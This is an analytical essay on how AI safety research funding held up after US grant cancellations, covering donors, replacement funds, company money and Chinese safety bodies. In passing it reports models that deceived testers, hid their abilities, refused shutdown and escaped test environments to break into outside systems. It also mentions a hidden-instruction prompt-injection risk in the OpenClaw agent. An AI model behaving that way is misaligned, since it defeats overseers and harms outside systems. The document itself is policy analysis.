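The cancellations don't seem to have hit computer science especially hard. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* covers 1,043 cancelled grants and lists 85 in computing, worth $44.6 million, which is 8% of the grants and 7% of the money. Given the subjects NSF was cancelling, many of the 85 were probably about who studies computing rather than AI safety.

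AI is one of the administration's favoured subjects. NSF named it as a priority in 2025, and the 2027 request would concentrate the agency's reduced budget on AI and quantum technology. Safety research that also makes models more reliable could therefore gain funding, while research at the same university on how AI spreads falsehoods could lose it, because NSF has said it will not support work meant to combat misinformation in ways that could limit Americans' free speech.

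One possible successor to the 2023 programme is AI Forge, a joint project of NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, reports that AI Forge expects to award between $750,000 and $3 million each to projects lasting up to a year, and that grantees must share their results as open source. Subjects include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control. A single large award could exceed a quarter of the total NSF announced under the earlier programme. But a year is too short for a doctorate, and the project's purpose is national security.

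### What universities lost all the same

The fall in new grants probably does more harm to AI safety than the cancellations. Doctoral students need support throughout a long degree, and professors who aren't sure of their next grant tend to admit fewer students. If a student costs a university $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, the $44.6 million of cancelled computing grants would have paid for about 450 student-years. By mid-September 2026, NSF had spent $1.8 billion less on grants than the year before. That is 40 times the cancelled amount, although only a small part of it would have gone to computing.

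Safety organisations recruit from this wider group. Someone who writes a thesis on computer security or statistics can later learn to test frontier models, even if no safety funder paid for the thesis. The loss of such a person would not appear in any count of AI safety grants.

The social sciences, which train many of the people who study how to govern AI, lost more. By August 2026, NSF's social science directorate had made 84 new awards that year, about 11% of its usual number. Most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none were in political science, economics or sociology.

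Restoring a grant doesn't make up for all of this. NSF kept the original end dates when it reinstated the University of California awards, so researchers had to apply for extra time to replace the weeks they had lost. Its guidance also explains what a university should do if the lead researcher has already left.

Universities lose independence as well as students when their funding is cut. An academic with a public grant can publish a weakness in a company's model without risking their salary or next contract. If that academic moves to an AI company, the field still has the researcher, but they may lose that freedom to publish.

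### When one donor fails

Private funding avoids NSF's politics, but a private funder can collapse. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which supported work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

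FTX's failure affected grantees in several countries at once because they shared a donor, even though they had different governments. Some also had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities with legal entities in both Britain and the United States, agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's creditors, so operating in two countries did not protect it.

Open Philanthropy, the field's other large donor, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. But just as demand for its grants rose, it paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered its standards.

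If each of the five centres in the earlier example has an independent 20% chance of closing for political reasons, the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%. If they also all depend on one donor with a 5% chance of failing, that chance rises to about 5%. A second donor able to pay for all the centres would reduce that risk, but a sixth centre in another country would barely change it.

Coefficient Giving is still the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has supported groups in Berkeley, Oxford and many other places. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, nearly four times what NSF announced under its own programme.

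A donor can also withdraw without going bankrupt. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several fields, so Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for grantees in those fields, whatever country they were in. This resembles a change in a safety institute's mandate, except that voters, courts and legislatures have no say in the donor's decision.

A fall in share prices may reduce the wealth of separate donors at the same time. Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also gives heavily to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic, and FTX put about $500 million into the company. A boom in AI companies would have the opposite effect and might bring the field more money than it could spend well.

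### Replacement funds

Governments, charities and companies have offered new money for safety research since 2025. The following amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Fund | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (British institute and partners) | £15 million (about $20 million) in July 2025; £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026 | 60 projects in eight countries in the first round |
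| Canadian institute's research programme | C$27 million (about $20 million), of which C$2.4 million awarded in 2025 | Researchers in Canada |
| AI Office tender (EU) | €9.08 million | Contractors, including American groups |
| AI Safety Science (Schmidt Sciences, an American charity) | $10 million in 2025 | 27 projects |
| AI Forge (NSF and DARPA) | $750,000 to $3 million a grant | American universities |

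The Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for alignment research, is the nearest thing to an international replacement for NSF's programme. The fund totals £27 million, more than three times the size of NSF's announced awards, and offers up to £1 million for each project. Its founding partners included the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

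Unlike a national grant scheme, the international fund can support a researcher in one country with money from another. If the US government cancelled an American academic's grant, the academic could apply to the fund without moving to London. The British institute also gives grantees advice from its own experts.

Like Canada and the EU, Britain probably didn't design its fund, the Alignment Project, to replace American grants. The project began after the cancellations, but Britain presented it as a response to increasingly capable AI. It could still replace some of the lost funding, because grantees can use the money whatever Britain's reason for offering it.

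None of the funds is nearly large enough to replace general science funding. The Alignment Project is worth less than 3% of what NSF withheld in one year. It can keep a few dozen specialised teams working, but it can't pay to train the thousands of scientists those teams would later recruit from.

### Whether company money is a hedge

AI companies have the money and a reason to spend it on safety. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has since promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society from AI's risks. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year. If 5% of that $1 billion went to safety research, it would exceed the Alignment Project's total.

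Company funding doesn't depend on Congress, and companies can pay much faster than NSF. They can also provide computing power, which universities often lack; Amazon offered Alignment Project grantees up to £5 million in computing credits. For technical problems that companies want to solve anyway, such as getting a model to follow its instructions, their support helps protect research from a federal cut.

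Companies can also change their priorities. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling systems more capable than humans. Five months later, it dissolved its internal team working on the same problem. A university lab that relied on this funding would have had reason to worry about whether OpenAI would offer more.

Company funding is also a poor substitute for public money when the research might embarrass the company. Few firms have an obvious reason to pay for a study that could delay their next release, or for research on misinformation produced with their own models. A grantee hoping for another grant may avoid such subjects without being told to. NSF has also stopped funding some of them, so the gaps in public and company funding partly overlap.

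A company has less influence over what researchers study or publish when it contributes to a pooled fund, where a public institute runs the competition and several governments and charities also contribute. The Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its funding without OpenAI's £5.6 million, and it could probably survive that.

Pooling offers less protection against US government decisions that affect the companies together. Nearly all the corporate partners are American, and an export order could stop them from giving foreign grantees access to new models even if they kept paying.

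## Whether the growth of Chinese safety bodies offsets Western losses

An American order cutting off foreign access to new models would do little harm to a researcher in Shanghai who studies Chinese models. China has frontier developers and, by ETO's count, publishes more AI safety articles than any country except the United States. Several Chinese safety bodies have grown since 2024, while American universities lost grants and the British institute temporarily lost access to some models. That growth offsets Western losses only if it covers the same dangers as the lost work and people outside China can use the results.

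### The main Chinese bodies

| Body | Type | Main work | Development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of research institutions | Meetings and contact with foreign experts | Held a dialogue on critical infrastructure in July |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research laboratory | Research and tests of severe risks | Its director became chair of a national standards group |
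| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Evaluations, reports and exchanges | Launched a new version of its risk monitor in July |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Safety benchmark | Added severe risks to the benchmark in February |
| TC260 | National standards committee | Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Published version 3.0 of the framework in September |
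| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Intergovernmental organisation | International cooperation | 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July |

CnAISDA is China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reported on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, that the government seemed to be putting it forward to represent China, which the International Network had left out. The association is called a research network in Chinese, and its best-known activities are meetings. It hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says it has brought together leading experts but faces obstacles to gaining influence. Such a network can talk to foreign institutes, but it would need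 its members' laboratories to take over any testing.

Shanghai AI Laboratory does more of the technical work. It has tested models for seven dangers, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, and crossing a "red line" means developers should suspend work on the model or stop using it. No model crossed a red line in an early round of these tests.

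TC260, which writes the national standards, set up a separate working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

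China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and its members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The training could eventually help these countries build safety teams, but China has not announced that WAICO will test models.

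### Research papers and who pays for them

Concordia AI provides most of the available counts of Chinese safety work. It promotes international cooperation, so it has a reason to show that Chinese researchers take severe risks seriously. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to brief OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. But it also publishes results that embarrass Chinese developers, which makes its reports more credible.

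Concordia counts technical papers on "frontier" safety, a much narrower definition than ETO's. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives examples such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, preventing misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing whether models seek power. ETO found an average of 94 Chinese articles a month between 2019 and 2024, while Concordia found nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024.

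Concordia's count rose to about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 in the 2024 report to 28 in the 2026 report. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about a tenth of the papers.

If Chinese researchers had been responding to the Western retreat, their output should have grown faster after it. Their monthly count of papers grew at roughly 90% a year between early 2024 and June 2025, and at roughly 75% a year over the next ten months. The later figures are for single months, so the apparent slowdown could be chance, but there is no sign of acceleration. The counts also don't measure the papers' quality.

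Few of these researchers work outside established institutions, and 20 of the 28 groups are at universities. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI safety for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says independent researchers have "basically no money". Chinese charities received about 14.6 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) for scientific research in 2023, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner and its bank account. A Western donor who wanted to shift grants to Chinese groups would therefore need the Chinese authorities' cooperation.

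### Tests and what companies disclose

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores models on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest score of any model rose in a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. It had just launched a new version of the platform, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

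Concordia's reports are the closest Chinese substitute for the public reports on leading models that the American centre stopped issuing in June 2026. They are also public, and they compare models from both countries. But Concordia was already publishing them before the American reports stopped, and it tests models only after their release, so it can't warn a government about a model before it comes out.

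CAICT has tested Chinese models since 2024. Its benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Version 2.0 added three categories, one of which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Early results for 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, which makes them less useful to anyone choosing or regulating a particular model. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new dangers.

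Chinese AI companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). At an average of 95 releases per company, the list probably includes many minor versions, and companies may have run private tests. The total also covers almost six years, so a recent improvement could be hard to see. Even so, a foreign institute that wanted to build on these companies' testing would usually find no published results to use.

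Chinese companies have produced more safety promises than results. Seventeen have signed a general set of safety commitments, and 13 signed another set on agents in February 2026. Frontier safety frameworks go further by setting out the tests and precautions a developer will use as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but there is no comparable Chinese total. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Both suggest at least some Chinese developers are paying more attention to safety.

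### Severe risks, content control and binding rules

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" standard may concern biological weapons, stolen personal data or political speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of test questions about "core socialist values" and argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model that avoids criticising the Communist Party may pass such a test and still help someone write malicious software.

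TC260 has paid increasing attention to severe risks in its framework. By late 2025 the framework covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI may begin to improve itself at a speed people can't predict or control. It describes models that deceived testers, hid their abilities or refused to shut down. It also describes models that escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds like the July attack on Hugging Face. It also lists illegal output as a risk and calls innovation the "first priority".

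Severe risks are still a minority of the official agenda. They make up one of the six categories in CAICT's benchmark, though its category for agents overlaps with them. The working group's six priorities for 2026 cover agent safety, guardrails, data protection, human-like chatbots, and ways to grade AI applications and companies' safety abilities. None is specifically about weapons or loss of control. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that another state-led benchmark would address data leaks and false answers.

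The framework is not binding, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, although it may show what later standards and regulations will require. China's binding rules mostly address other problems, such as AI partners for minors, which new rules banned in 2026. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed AI laws that would cover extreme risks, but the government has not said whether or when it will pass a general AI law. European law already requires developers of the most capable models to assess such risks, and China does not yet have an equivalent requirement that could serve as a backup.

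### Whether China was responding to the West

If the Western retreat caused China's growth, the main Chinese decisions should have come after January 2025, when Trump repealed Biden's AI order.

| Date | Chinese decision | Could it be a response? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | No |
| 2024 | First CAICT benchmark | No |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | No |
| January 2025 | TC260's plan for a system of safety standards | Very unlikely |
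| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Unlikely |
| July 2025 | Proposal for WAICO | Possibly |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Possibly, but it updated an earlier text |
| February and March 2026 | New benchmark and standards group | Possibly, but there were domestic causes |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Unlikely |

CnAISDA became public only 17 days after Trump's repeal, before the American or British institute had changed its name. Its founders could have expected an American change of course after the November 2024 election, but other countries' institutes had already been working together without China for more than a year. A wish to join that group explains the launch better than a plan to replace any of its members.

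The older documents suggest continuity too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) put Xi's 2023 initiative into practice, and the committee had identified self-improving algorithms as a danger as early as 2019. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023.

In early 2026 a more immediate concern was OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. It spread quickly in China, and officials warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. TC260 set up its safety group while officials were issuing these warnings, though it had probably begun planning earlier. Anthropic's Mythos then put AI safety back on the agenda between China and the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety,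 Huh?*. By the time version 3.0 of the framework appeared, Washington was also taking more interest in AI risk.

WAICO is the best candidate for a Chinese response to the American retreat. China proposed it five months after the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the American rejection of UN-led governance may have made a Chinese organisation more attractive to other countries. But Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The American retreat may have given China an opportunity to carry out a plan it already had.

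### The case for counting China in a hedge

Chinese politics do not follow American politics, so a US budget cut or change of president would not close a laboratory in Shanghai. In 2025, the British and American institutes and the International Network all dropped "safety" from their names, while China expanded its framework and launched an association with "safety" in its English name.

Much of the Chinese work is also available abroad. Researchers anywhere can read the published papers and download Chinese open-weight models to test whether a safety method works on them. If Western laboratories lost funding, this work could keep some lines of research going and give the field new methods, whether or not the Chinese researchers intended to help their Western colleagues.

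China could also preserve a different kind of expertise, which no European or Canadian institute could easily replace. Its researchers and officials have practical experience with models that millions of people in China use, and with developers that Western institutes have little chance to question.

### The case against

The bodies in the table should count as roughly one institution in the event of a political shock in Beijing, because they all depend on the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, guides TC260's framework. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and state agencies provide most of the leaders of the new standards group. Concordia is not a government agency, but it needs official tolerance to operate. If the Party decided that warnings about loss of control were holding back Chinese companies, it could restrain all of these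 bodies together.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says Western warnings of catastrophe seem remote to many people in China, and describes a confidence that the government could unplug a dangerous system, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. That confidence could weaken support for research on models that resist shutdown, even though TC260's latest framework treats such behaviour as a real risk.

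Chinese testers also can't replace the British institute's work on unreleased American models. Concordia can score models after their release, but an American developer is very unlikely to give a Chinese body early access, and the US government would probably forbid it. China is therefore least able to perform the functions that stopped during the 2026 interruptions.

Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. In October 2026 Concordia analysed new Chinese export controls on AI and concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. But the controls show that Beijing, like Washington, is willing to limit what leaves the country. In the United States, *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security, and the Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The House bill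 for the American centre would exclude adversary countries from the centre's exchanges with foreign institutes. A Western researcher who worked closely with a Chinese laboratory could face suspicion in both China and the United States.

### Which work could cross the divide

Rivals can cooperate on some areas of AI safety and not others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both the benefits and the security risks of cooperation depend on the area of research. The table applies that argument to the main kinds of safety work. Its ratings are judgements based on what each side would have to reveal.

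| Work | Could it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for running and reporting tests | Yes | They reveal little about any particular model |
| Tests of open-weight models | Yes | Both sides can examine the same weights |
| Published research on alignment and interpretability | Mostly | Anyone can use it, but some of it may also make models more capable |
| Tests for help with weapons | In outline | Detailed questions and answers could help an attacker |
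| New software flaws found by a model | Rarely | The other side could exploit them before anyone repaired them |
| Tests of unreleased closed models | No | The developer and its government would have to allow access |

Work that is easy to share mostly preserves knowledge, but the work governments need during a shock is harder to share. A useful intermediate step would be for countries to accept one another's test results. At the standards group's first meeting, Zhou Bowen called for exploring this. Governments would need enough detail to trust a foreign result, which would be difficult with CAICT's results because it hides models' names.

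Chinese and American experts already meet in several settings. Besides visiting OpenAI, Concordia helped run a workshop on AI crises alongside the 2026 Munich Security Conference, with partners from Tsinghua University, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. CnAISDA's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) covered evaluation, standards and cooperation. These meetings let experts compare methods without waiting for a treaty, though the participants can't make commitments for their governments.

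In late September 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits too, with the next round planned for November. The channel could help one government warn the other if an agent escaped from a test and attacked systems abroad, but it would not give either country's testers access to the other's unreleased models. Because the channel needs both leaders' support, a dispute over trade or Taiwan could close it.
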